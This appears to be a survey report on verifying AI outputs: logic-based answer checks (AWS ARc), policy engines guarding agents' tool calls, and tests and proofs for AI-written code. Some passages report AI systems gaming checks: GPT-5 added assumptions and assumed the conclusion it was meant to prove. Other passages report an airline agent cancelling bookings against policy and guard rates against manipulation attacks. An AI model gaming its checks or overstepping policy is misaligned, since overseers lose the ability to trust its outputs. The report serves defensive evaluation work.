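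Kim and colleagues rescored 20 checkers on a second public set of 831 entries to see how much the definition matters. They singled out four kinds of error in which the cited paper exists, including wrong conferences and incomplete author lists. These errors make up 27% of the wrong entries. They scored the checkers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for guessing.

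| Checker | All four count as errors | All four left out | Flags on all four count as false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based tool, then Sonnet 4.6 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Rule-based tool | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The cascade ranks first if flags on these entries are counted as correct or excluded from scoring. If they are counted as false alarms, the rule-based tool ranks first and 16 of the 20 checkers change rank. This hurts the cascade more because it flags 99% of these entries, while the tool alone flags 60%.

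Even the last column doesn't match ICML's definition, because it still counts flags as correct when a real paper is cited with another paper's authors. The development set has 67 such entries, and the rule-based tool flags 66 of them. Under ICML's instructions, all 66 would be false alarms, so the tool might lose first place again.

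## Checking answers about a written policy with logic

Whether a customer is due a refund depends on how several policy rules apply to their case, so a checker has to work out what follows from those rules. It can't look up the answer in a database, as it could to check whether a cited paper exists.

AWS's logic-based service, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), checks answers against a written policy by translating both into formulas. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and compares it with judge models and small checking models. All but one of these researchers work for AWS.

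### From a policy document to rules

ARc translates the policy once, before any customer asks a question. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. A park's admission policy, for example, yields a true-or-false variable for the low season, numbers for the fees and this rule:

low season → admission fee = 0.75 × regular fee

ARc then combines the passages and merges variables with similar meanings. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. A person spending two minutes on each rule would need about 49 hours to read them all.

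The translation may contain errors, so ARc helps people look for them. It warns about unused variables and contradictory rules, and it displays the rules in structured English, using fixed templates so that no language model can distort the wording. ARc also generates test scenarios from the rules. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends starting with these scenarios, because the customer only has to say whether each one could happen.

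Every variable has a description in ordinary English that the language models later use to translate answers. AWS's user guide page *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy. If the description of a variable for length of service doesn't specify months, a model may fail to convert "2 years" to 24.

### From an answer to a verdict

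When an answer arrives, three language models independently translate the question and answer into the policy's variables. Each translation has premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion (the claim to check). For the shop's laptop, the premise is days = 45 and the conclusion is allowed = true.

ARc uses an SMT solver to compare the translations, so formulas that look different but mean the same thing count as agreeing. By default, all three models have to agree. If they don't, the verdict is "ambiguous" and the operator sees two competing translations.

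According to *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), an SMT solver typically has two parts. One handles the logical structure and treats a condition such as "days ≤ 30" as either true or false. The other applies a theory, such as arithmetic, to check whether a set of these conditions can all be true at once. With the shop's rule, allowed → days ≤ 30, the logical part derives that a permitted return requires "days ≤ 30", and the arithmetic part finds that this conflicts with days = 45.

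ARc gets its verdict by having the solver test the rules and premises alone, then with the conclusion true, then with it false.

| Verdict | Rules and premises alone | With the conclusion true | With the conclusion false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Invalid | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Satisfiable | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Impossible | Impossible | – | – |

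A valid conclusion follows from the rules and premises, while a satisfiable one is only compatible with them. Suppose the laptop arrived 20 days ago and the assistant says the customer can return it. The shop's rule excludes returns after 30 days but doesn't guarantee that every earlier return is allowed. The verdict is therefore "satisfiable" until someone adds the rule days ≤ 30 → allowed. A human reader would assume this rule, but the solver uses only the rules it has.

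### The park-admission example

An, Bayless and colleagues illustrate the method with a park that charges $50 for admission, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the admission fee with credits, which are worth $1 each, cost $0.60 and come in packs of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

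A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season. A chatbot says no.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Part paid with credits | – | $15.00 |
| Part paid in cash | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Price of the credits | – | $9.00 |
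| Expense before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Expense with tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

With 15 credits, the senior gets in for $35.34 and has six cents left. No other number of credits works. Ten would leave the total at $37.54, and 20 would exceed half of the admission fee.

Two Claude models from 2025, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, judged the chatbot's answer valid. Both considered credits but dismissed them because the discount was smaller, without calculating the total.

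ARc returned "satisfiable". The solver found one case in which the senior buys 15 credits and gets in, and another in which the senior buys none and doesn't. "Not enough" therefore doesn't follow from the policy, and the answer doesn't pass.

This result depends on how the language model translated the tax rule, with "final expense" meaning the money the senior actually spends. If the tax applied to the full admission fee of $38.125, the total would be $35.94 and the chatbot would be right. The solver can't determine which meaning the park intended.

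### Results on ConditionalQA-logic

The main comparison uses questions from ConditionalQA, a dataset in which many answers hold only under stated conditions. An, Bayless and colleagues took 391 questions, 14 of them unanswerable, about 59 documents. They created wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 correct items and 186 wrong ones. Each checker judged all 563 items three times. ARc used rules that nobody had vetted.

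In the table, any verdict other than "valid" counts as not passing. The judge model is Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Checker | False acceptances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 1.8% | 85.1% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 2.5% | 83.1% |
| ARc, one translation only | 4.8% | 72.0% |
| Three judges in agreement | 5.4% | 67.6% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 8.8% | 45.0% |
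| MiniCheck | 34.9% | 15.6% |

ARc accepted the fewest wrong answers of the checkers in the table, but it also failed to pass six of every seven correct ones. It passed so few answers in large part because all three translations had to agree. With only one translation, its error rates were close to those of the three judges. MiniCheck, the small model that compares claims with a source, accepted more than a third of the wrong answers.

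LINC, an earlier system that also translates text into logic, accepted only one wrong answer in 558 decisions. But it passed only 6.6% of the correct ones and failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of its 1,689 attempts.

ARc and the judge with extended thinking differ less in practice than in their false-acceptance rates. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 answers, 50 of which are wrong.

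| | ARc | Judge with extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers passed | 142 | 522 |
| Wrong answers passed | about 1 | about 4 |
| Share of passed answers that are wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Answers left for revision or review | 857 | 473 |

An answer that ARc accepts is therefore only slightly more likely to be right than one the judge accepts. ARc accepts fewer wrong answers largely because it accepts fewer answers overall. Whether preventing three more errors justifies 384 more reviews depends on how serious an error is.

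The measured rates are also uncertain. Each item appears three times, so ARc's ten false acceptances could come from as few as four different items. An, Bayless and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanically altered answers may not represent the errors language models make. They also haven't published the altered dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the evaluation, which the developer ran on its own product.

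### Soundness and the advertised 99%

An, Bayless and colleagues judge checkers mainly by a measure they call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted / all answers checked)

ARc accepted 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, so its soundness is 99.4%, above the target of 99%. Soundness was 98.2% for the three judges when they agreed. The paper justifies the measure on the grounds that companies whose chatbots handle thousands of requests a day want to know how likely any one request is to receive a wrong approval.

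A checker that rejects everything would have 100% soundness. The paper acknowledges that this measure favors abstaining, so it also reports recall, the share of correct answers that pass, which is 14.9% for ARc.

Soundness also depends on the base rate of wrong answers. It equals 1 − *ba*, where *b* is the base rate and *a* is the false-acceptance rate. A third of the test answers are wrong, which makes the 99% target hard to reach. If only one in ten were wrong, the judge with extended thinking would reach 99.1% with the same error rates.

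AWS advertises a different measure, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and repeats the figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). Neither announcement explains how AWS calculated it. On ConditionalQA-logic, ARc detected 14.9% of the correct responses. Its accuracy over all decisions was 42.4%, compared with 67% for a program that accepted every answer. The advertised figure is close to ARc's soundness, but a customer would probably read it to mean that nearly all correct answers pass.

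### Revising answers that don't pass

An, Bayless and colleagues argue that low recall is acceptable in regulated industries, where wrongly promising a customer an interest-free loan does more harm than holding back a correct answer. If an answer doesn't pass, a language model can revise it using ARc's feedback, or the system can refer the customer to a person.

They tested revision on human-vetted policies from six businesses. ARc classified 9% of the answers as valid at first and 46% after three rounds of revision. Most of the gain came from answers that had been merely satisfiable. For these, ARc supplies one scenario in which the answer is true and one in which it is false, so the model can add the missing condition. For example, the park's chatbot could change its answer to "not enough, unless you buy 15 credits".

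Within five rounds, 83% of invalid answers and 69% of satisfiable ones became valid, compared with 25% of ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones. Rewording the answer often can't fix an ambiguous translation, because the policy's variables need to change.

The 46% figure is based on ARc's own verdicts, and the paper reports no human grades for those revised answers. The 14 unanswerable questions in ConditionalQA-logic are a small test of whether revision leads a checker to accept wrong answers, because no revised answer to them should pass. After up to ten rounds, ARc had accepted an answer to one of these questions, the three judges had agreed to accept answers to nine, and a single Claude Sonnet 3.7 judge had accepted answers to all 14. ARc also accepted fewer answers overall, since the share it judged valid on the full dataset rose only from 10.5% to 23.6%.

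### An airline policy vetted by people

An, Bayless and colleagues measured the effect of human vetting by translating Ryanair's refund policy into logical rules and testing the rules before and after people corrected them. The 62 test cases included statements from the policy, as well as questions and answers written by a language model and by three people.

| | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
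| Wrong answers accepted | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Correct answers not passed | 33 of 44 | 24 of 44 |

Vetting took several hours and improved both results, although more than half of the correct answers still didn't pass. The sample is too small to show that false acceptances have disappeared, because a checker that accepted 15% of wrong answers would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of 18. Only about a third of the tests were new, because the people vetting the rules had used the others during vetting.

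Some of the problems were in ARc's translation of the policy. Under the policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but exceptions listed later include passengers whom the airline refused to board. ARc had turned the general statement and this exception into two unconditional rules. Both applied to a passenger refused boarding, so one required a refund and the other ruled it out. The reviewers found the conflict through the verdict "impossible".

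Others were in the policy itself. It offers a refund for delays of at least five hours but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway can claim one. It is also unclear about what happens when a death occurs on the day of travel rather than before it. Only someone who knows what the airline intended can decide such cases.

### Time, cost and stated limits

Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because it requires three language-model calls, and more variables make it slower. AWS charges for each request, whatever the verdict. ARc can check only complete answers, so it can't check a chatbot's text as the chatbot writes and displays it. The service works only in English and limits each source document to 50,000 characters, although customers can split longer documents and merge the results.

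An, Bayless and colleagues say that policies can be difficult to translate into logic when they have tables of numbers, cross-references between sections or unstated assumptions. Unclear pronouns and time periods in answers also cause errors. The solver may run out of time on exponents and other complicated arithmetic.

ARc reports its verdict but doesn't block the answer, so the operator's software has to act on the verdict. ARc also ignores text unrelated to the policy, so an answer about refunds could pass even if it contained an insult.

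AWS has since automated part of the vetting. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes one procedure that changes a policy's rules until they pass the customer's tests and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguous translations. Both should save work, but rules that pass every test may still be wrong in cases that nobody tested, so a customer who relies on the first procedure should hold back some tests to check the revised rules.

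### What the solver proves

If ARc returns "valid", the solver has proved that the translated conclusion follows from the translated rules and premises. This step is exact, and another solver or a theorem prover can confirm the result.

The translation of the policy and the answer into logic has no such proof. If all three language models mistranslate a sentence in the same way, ARc records full confidence and the solver reasons correctly from the wrong formula. Agreement between the models is therefore only evidence that the translation is correct, though it reduced false acceptances from 4.8% to 1.8% in the comparison.

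The solver also assumes that the premises are true, and some of them may come from the answer being checked. Suppose a customer asks whether they can return a laptop but doesn't say when it arrived. The assistant replies, "Since your laptop arrived 10 days ago, you can return it." ARc can treat the 10 days as a premise and find the conclusion valid, even if the laptop arrived 45 days ago. To prevent this, the shop would have to take the date from its order records.

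ARc lists any parts of an answer that the models couldn't translate. A "valid" verdict doesn't cover these parts, so an application that reads only the verdict would miss them.

### Checking the translation

Since the solver's step is exact, recent research concentrates on the translation. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate 303 logic problems and prove the answers in Lean, whose proof checker verified every step. When the models translated and proved in one pass, they showed little sign of distorting the translation to make a proof work. The results were worse when the models had to finalize the translation before starting the proof. GPT-5 sometimes added assumptions afterwards, which can be detected by comparing the two stages. In 59 of the 105 cases examined, it assumed the conclusion it was supposed to prove.

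DeepSeek-R1 more often mistranslated the problem at the start and then reasoned consistently from the mistake, which is harder to detect. In one problem, it turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores, and a judge model didn't detect the error. ARc fixes its rules before any answer arrives, so the models that translate answers can't add new rules, but they can still mistranslate in this way.

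One way to look for such mistakes is to translate the formula back into English and then into logic again. A solver can then check whether the two formulas are equivalent by searching for a case in which one is true and the other false. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. At first, the two formulas were equivalent for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After a language model located and repaired faulty steps, the share rose to between 79% and 95%.

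Equivalence still doesn't guarantee a correct translation. If the first formula leaves out the condition that a returned laptop must be undamaged, the English version made from it will leave it out too, and the second formula will match the first. A separate entailment model found a likely change of meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas were equivalent, compared with 29% of the others. These figures are rough because the entailment model also makes mistakes.

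*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) addresses omissions more directly by checking whether the formula covers each clause of the original sentence.

Choosing the most common translation can also go wrong. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026), by Acar and Goldweber of AWS, examines security requirements for cloud systems. One requires logging for all methods, meaning the operations a service offers. Of ten translations, four accepted a service with no methods, making this the most common version. Only the stricter version, which required at least one method with logging, was right, and it appeared three times.

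Their alternative uses a solver to order the translations from strictest to most permissive. A language model starts with the strictest and considers only the extra cases that the next translation would allow. The search stops if any of these would violate the requirement. For 20 requirements with conflicting translations, this method never chose one that was too permissive, while the most common translation was too permissive in five cases. When the same model assessed each translation as a whole, it also chose one that was too permissive in five cases, and it rejected every translation in six others.

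The method can still fail. Acar and Goldweber confirmed three unsafe choices in a further 152 requirements, but they inspected only the cases a judge model had flagged. They used the same model to write the translations, guide the search and flag errors, so it could repeat a misreading in all three tasks.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) uses a hand-built English grammar to derive the possible meanings of a sentence, then has a solver check whether the sentence's translation into logic matches one of them. The verdict therefore doesn't rely on a language model. For instance, "Every student read a book" can mean that they all read the same book or that each read some book. The program accepts a translation of either meaning, even if the writer meant only one.

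On 1,000 long sentences paired with deliberately altered formulas, the program rejected every wrong formula. The best judge model in the test, which had only 7 billion parameters, rejected half of them. When Clark and Katz allowed a reasoning program to answer only questions for which every translation had passed, all its answers were right, but it answered only 26%, 57% and 70% of the questions in three benchmarks. These benchmarks use short, regular sentences, so a refund policy with nested exceptions would probably leave more questions unanswered.

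## Checking an agent's actions against written rules

When an AI agent acts through other software, its output may be a refund, a payment or a deleted file. A shop can correct a false statement in a chat the next day, but it may never recover a payment, so the check has to finish before the action runs. Many developers do this with a policy engine, a program that compares each proposed action with written rules and allows or denies it.

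### How a policy engine works

An agent acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `cancel_order` with an order number and a refund destination. Before running the call, the surrounding software passes it to the rule engine, which looks up the facts that the rules mention, ideally in the company's own records, and evaluates the rules. If the rules allow the call, the software runs it; otherwise, the agent usually receives a reason and can propose something else.

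Some rules depend on earlier actions, such as a rule that an agent may change an order only once, so the engine needs a history of those actions. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that checks each call against the calls so far and records the result after an allowed call has finished. When it denies a call, it shows the agent which argument failed and the code of the condition.

### A refund rule, from sentence to verdict

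Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, take a rule from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. The retailer refunds a cancelled order only to the original payment source. A language model reads the policy once, in advance, and writes a function called `check_refund_mode` for this rule. It also records that the function has to run before every `cancel_order` call. The function takes the order number, the payment source and the refund target, and makes one comparison:

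`refund_target == payment_source`

Suppose a customer paid for order 1042 by credit card and wants the refund on a gift card. The agent proposes to cancel the order with the gift card as the refund target. Two of the three inputs are in the call, and a small language model finds the third, "credit card", in the record of the agent's work so far. The refund target differs from the original payment method, so the call doesn't run and the agent receives a message about the violation. If it then proposes a refund to the credit card, the call passes.

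If the payment source hasn't come up yet, the function returns "unknown". Under the paper's definition of compliance, only "false" is a violation, so a shop that copies this design should decide whether "unknown" blocks a refund.

With checks like this one, the open model Qwen3-30B completed 45% of the retail tasks, up from 34%. On telecom tasks, where it received the customer's details at the start, checks written from the policy raised its score from 32% to 42%. Adding rules based on the agent's errors raised the score to 71%, and further checks that the agent had done everything the task required raised it to 88%. Most of the gain therefore came from requirements that the policy didn't state clearly. For example, the policy allowed "at most" 2 GB of extra data, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Rules found this way may fit the benchmark better than a real telecom company.

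### Writing rules in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language for access rules from AWS. In Cedar, the refund rule could look like this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"cancelOrder", resource)
when { context.refundTarget == resource.paymentSource };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, here the agent, and the resource is the order. The context holds the other details of the request. Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so it denies any request that no rule matches. A separate schema lists the types and attributes that rules may use, so Cedar's validator can reject a rule with a misspelled attribute.

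In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write Cedar rules from an agent's instructions, its tool descriptions and a policy document. Cedar's parser and analysis tools check each draft for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A judge model then compares the draft with the original text, and any faults go back to the model that wrote the draft.

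They tested the method on an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records, adding some rules from an existing records server. They then replayed recorded runs through the engine. It would have blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which the agent tried to change a record during an ordinary task, and all 99 runs with prompts designed to manipulate the agent. The engine therefore hardly distinguished between the two kinds of run, and a program that refused every change would have scored about the same.

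Two of the rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before any change. The benchmark has no safety policy of its own, so the recorded agents probably had no reason to do either. The rules might allow far more changes from an agent that knew them. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules covered but did not count the legitimate actions that the rules blocked.

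Cedar's parser also can't tell whether a valid rule is the one the company wanted. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, address this by fixing the target before a model writes the policy. In their example, a musician shares an album. Band members and the producer may download its tracks, except tracks under embargo. A reviewer, who can be a person or a language model, approves a short formula for each sentence. AutoCedar combines the formulas into floors, which contain requests the policy must allow, and ceilings, which contain all the requests it may allow:

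floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

An SMT solver checks both relations for every possible request. When Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule by hand, the solver returned a counterexample in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, a request that should have failed. AutoCedar passes such counterexamples to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy.

Given ready-made floors and ceilings, AutoCedar produced a passing policy for all 221 tasks in its benchmark. Each task took 9 to 25 seconds and cost $0.02 to $0.04 on average, depending on the model. In a harder test, where AutoCedar had to derive the floors and ceilings from ordinary language, it matched the correct policy in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Another 19 policies passed every check but were incorrect because the floors or ceilings were wrong.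 In 17 of them, the floor required the policy to allow something it should have denied. These experiments tested how well AutoCedar writes rules, so they did not measure blocked actions or delay in a running agent.

### LeanGuard

Even correct rules are of little use if the engine evaluates them wrongly. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, wrote their engine in Lean so that they could prove its decisions correct. It uses three kinds of rules and allows a call under this condition:

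allow = some permit holds, and every applicable requirement holds, and no forbid applies, and no error occurs

The last part means that the engine denies an action when data is missing. If it can't read an order's status, for example, it doesn't assume that the order is still pending. Rules can also refer to the past, for example by requiring that the agent has already looked up the order.

The researchers separately defined what each rule means in temporal logic. They proved that the engine allows a call exactly when the call and its history satisfy that definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so the engine doesn't have to construct a proof for each call.

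For τ²-bench, a language model drafted the rules from the benchmark's policies and people corrected them. The final set has 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean. Five Qwen models then each attempted 278 tasks. The table includes ToolSafe, a guard that uses a trained model to check each call.

| | Runs with a forbidden action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 72.7% |
| ToolSafe | 1.6% | 71.6% |
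| LeanGuard, denial without a reason | 0% | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard, denial with a reason | 0% | 70.9% |

LeanGuard's 0% is guaranteed, because "forbidden" here means forbidden by its own rules. ToolSafe's small improvement could be due to chance. The drop in completed tasks under LeanGuard is statistically significant only when the agent isn't told why an action was denied. Most of the drop is in retail, where completion fell from 74% to 66% even when the agent was given reasons.

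LeanGuard interfered much more with legitimate tasks on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. It reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The researchers had let the agents read data but not change it, so bookings, trades and emails failed. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely require changes, completion stayed at 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%. Granting more permissions would restore some of the lost tasks and probably let some attacks through.

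In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool call that changed anything. The harm was in the agent's text, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, and LeanGuard can't stop that because it checks only tool calls.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a permitted version of a denied call. Among 252 recorded denials caused by wrong arguments, it found a provably allowed alternative for 88. In 64 of these, the fix was to send the refund to the original payment method. The search took a median of 2 milliseconds. The paper doesn't report the delay for an ordinary check.

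### Judge models in the same role

*Jev-Guard* (2026) compares two guards that check an agent's actions before they run. Both apply fixed rules about what the agent may touch, but the policy guard adds a permission check against an editable tree of policies, while the other adds a language-model judge. Neither guard let through any violation that the test covered, and no attack reached its goal. Checking took 1.33 seconds per normal task with the policy guard and 4.80 seconds with the judge. However, agents completed 51 of 64 normal tasks with the policy guard and 57 with the judge. The policy guard denied 25 actions in these tasks and the judge denied 3, though some of these denials may have been right.

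Judges that read only the conversation can miss forbidden actions. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an airline agent that politely cancels a reservation against policy. Human reviewers confirmed 11 such actions in a sample of 120 conversations. A judge model that reviewed the conversations afterwards passed 10 or 11 of these 11 cases, even when it had the policy. A stronger judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

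A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a change and whether one had occurred. But the rule relied on the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was called for, and a real airline doesn't have one. The airline would need rules that use its records to determine whether a cancellation is allowed.

### False records and wrong rules

A rule engine's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its records. Im also tested safeguards that review a change before the agent makes it. They didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes, and they rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they received left out the order's status and whether the customer had logged in.

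In the LeanGuard experiments, a language model stood in for the screen on which customers confirm a change, and it sometimes recorded a confirmation that didn't match what the customer had agreed to. The proof covers how the engine uses a confirmation record, but not whether the record is true. Bhat and colleagues' refund check has a similar weakness if the agent's working record takes the payment source from the customer's claim.

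Like other rule-based checks, an engine can give repeatable verdicts from wrong rules, as *ToolGuardian* (2026) acknowledges of its own engine. In the album example, a model could define "band member" as a role that any user may hold. Members of other bands could then download the album, and later checks wouldn't catch the error because they all use the same definition. Logic-based checks of answers have the same translation problem.

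Rules can also be too strict. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes a rule, added after the main experiment, that required an agent to use its tools in a fixed order. The rule caught all 50 planted errors of one kind, but also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the existing rules had passed.

### How well people read access policies

Companies rely on people to find wrong rules, but policies can be hard to read. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2026) tested this with 41 graduate students and software engineers. The policies controlled access to cloud storage rather than agents' actions, but they used similar allow and deny rules.

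In the hardest task, participants compared two versions of a policy and had to list any files to which access had been removed. The versions looked different but allowed the same requests, so the right answer was "none". Of the 41 participants, 16 (39%) answered correctly from the policy text, and 38 (93%) did with PolicySummarizer, a tool that describes what a policy allows.

The tool first derives an exact pattern for the permitted files, which can be thousands of characters long. A language model shortens the pattern, and the tool measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. If the match is too poor, the tool shows the exact pattern instead.

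Everyone did the task from the text first and then repeated it with the tool, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers estimate that practice alone could have raised the result to about 70%. A solver could also have proved directly that the two versions were equivalent. The 39% figure is still a warning for any company that relies on someone reading through its rules before use.

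Language models, too, had trouble with such policies, which a policy engine evaluates exactly. Reasoning models from 2025 correctly predicted whether a policy would allow a request in only 59% to 68% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

### Rules that need judgment

Bhat and colleagues give "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that code can't check reliably. A company can replace it with a deadline, such as four hours, but the engine then enforces the deadline rather than the original rule. Strict checks of vague rules can also block too much. One policy in their tests warned agents against calling tools before they had the necessary information. The cautious checks written from it made agents less helpful on tasks they could have completed safely.

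Intent is similarly hard to express in rules. In *AgentTrust* (2026), fixed rules correctly classified only 48% of actions in a collection of mainly attacks that depend on intent, while four judge models correctly classified 84% to 85%. On 630 actions of more familiar kinds, the rules alone had a false-acceptance rate of 6.1%. Adding a judge that intervened only when confident lowered that rate to 0.9% and left the false-alarm rate at 2.1%.

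*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) combines the two methods within a single policy. It turns the policy into a Python program that does the exact work itself and sends narrow questions to a small language model. In one task, a fitness app's messages must be a single sentence of fewer than 18 words and must not sound judgmental. Code counts the words and sentences, the model assesses the tone, and more code combines the answers. A shop could similarly have a model decide whether a message is urgent and code check whether a reply went out within an hour.

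A strong model writes the program and improves it over several rounds. In each round, other model calls look for cases where the program departs from the policy. Another call uses the full policy to label each new case, and the case counts only if this label matches the intended one.

With the small model GPT-5.4 nano, this raised accuracy on three tasks from 56–60% with the whole policy in one prompt to 82–87%. On a fourth task, identifying which items on a screen a user means, the score rose from 38% to 78%.

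The programs also gave more consistent verdicts. Mazza and Levi ran the fourth task five times. With two inexpensive models running the program, 5% to 7% of the verdicts changed at least once. When two leading reasoning models judged the whole policy directly, 26% to 37% changed. The researchers estimate that the programs cost 9 to 47 times less to run than the cheaper of the two reasoning models.

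SCOPE offers no formal guarantee, because its programs learn from a strong model's interpretation of the policy, and that interpretation may be wrong. Its effect on a working agent, including how many legitimate actions it would block, is still unknown, because Mazza and Levi tested it only on recorded messages, conversations and plans.

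## Checking AI-written code with tests and proofs

A policy engine checks each of an agent's actions as it comes up. But when a model writes a program, the shop may run it thousands of times on future orders, so someone has to decide in advance whether it will work. Programmers usually do this with tests, which try the program on a few chosen inputs. A proof can cover every input, and in 2026 AI systems wrote such proofs for large amounts of existing software.

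### What a passing test establishes

A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Like other rule-based checks, it takes little time or computing power to repeat, so programmers can run it after every change to the code.

Suppose a model writes a function for the shop with the 30-day return period, and the function allows a return if `days < 30`. One test checks that 10 days gives "yes", another checks that 45 days gives "no", and both pass. The function is still wrong, because it rejects returns on day 30. The tests establish only that it handles 10 and 45 correctly. It is reasonable to assume from them that it also handles 11, but not that it handles 30.

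A model that writes tests for its own code may repeat the same misreading in both. If it takes "within 30 days" to mean "fewer than 30", it will write a test that expects "no" on day 30, and its function will pass.

Tests can also reject correct programs, usually because they require something the task did not. If a test checks for the exact message "Return period expired", a function that returns "The 30-day return period has ended" will fail.

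Both kinds of error can occur in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 faults from open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of the fault, and changes the code. Tests that the model hasn't seen then check whether the fault is gone and whether what worked before still works. These tests come from the project itself, often from the programmers who originally repaired the fault, so they may reject a correct change because it lacks a name or message that isn't in the description. A change can also pass every test when the project's maintainers would refuse it, for instance because it handles only the case in the description or makes the code harder to maintain. The benchmark score, which is the share of tasks on which a model passes the tests, may therefore be higher or lower than the share of its work that a project could use.

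### Scientific programs with the right output

Some faults don't show in a program's output. In *More with Less*, Shen, Xu and Zhang (2026) had three open language models translate 30 small scientific programs between CUDA, OpenMP and SYCL, in all six directions. These are systems for spreading a calculation over many processors. They cite an estimate that translating such programs by hand can cost more than $11 million per 100,000 lines.

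Their software compiles each translation, runs it, and counts it as equivalent to the original if it ends without an error code and doesn't print "FAIL". Otherwise, it sends the program to a repair procedure that suits the error. If a run takes too long, the software can shrink the test problem, so a pass may apply to a smaller calculation than the original.

A translation can meet these conditions and still be useless. A program meant for a graphics processor may silently fall back to the ordinary CPU, where it prints the right numbers but may be far too slow for a real problem. A program whose parallel parts interfere with each other may give the right answer in one run and a wrong one in the next. Shen and colleagues therefore had a language model review the translations afterwards, and it flagged programs that had passed both the compiler and the output check. A judge that reads the code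 can detect that no work reaches the graphics processor. They used the judge only for this audit, while the compiler and the program runs determine what needs repair during translation.

### Trying inputs and proving a property

This three-line function in Java should return the size of a number without its sign, so that both 7 and −7 give 7:

```
static int size(int x) {
    return x < 0 ? -x : x;
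}
```

The middle line returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The result should never be negative. Tests with 7, −7 and 0 all pass, and so would nearly any other test.

Programmers can also use fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs, often by altering earlier ones, and checks for crashes and other visible failures. But only one of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a Java integer makes this function fail, so a million random inputs would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it.

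A proof divides the possible inputs into groups and shows that the property holds for each:

| Input | Result | At least 0? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2,147,483,647 | x | Yes |
| −2,147,483,647 to −1 | −x | Yes |
| −2,147,483,648 | −2,147,483,648 | No |

The largest Java `int` is 2,147,483,647. Reversing the sign of the lowest, -2,147,483,648, would give a number one higher than the maximum, so the result wraps around to the lowest number again. The proof therefore can't succeed, and the attempt reveals the input that causes the problem.

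For this function, a computer could try all 4.3 billion inputs in seconds. Two such inputs would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take 585 years to test at a billion per second. The number of possible files of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. A proof can still cover all of those files, because each step can apply to a whole group of inputs without running the code on each one.

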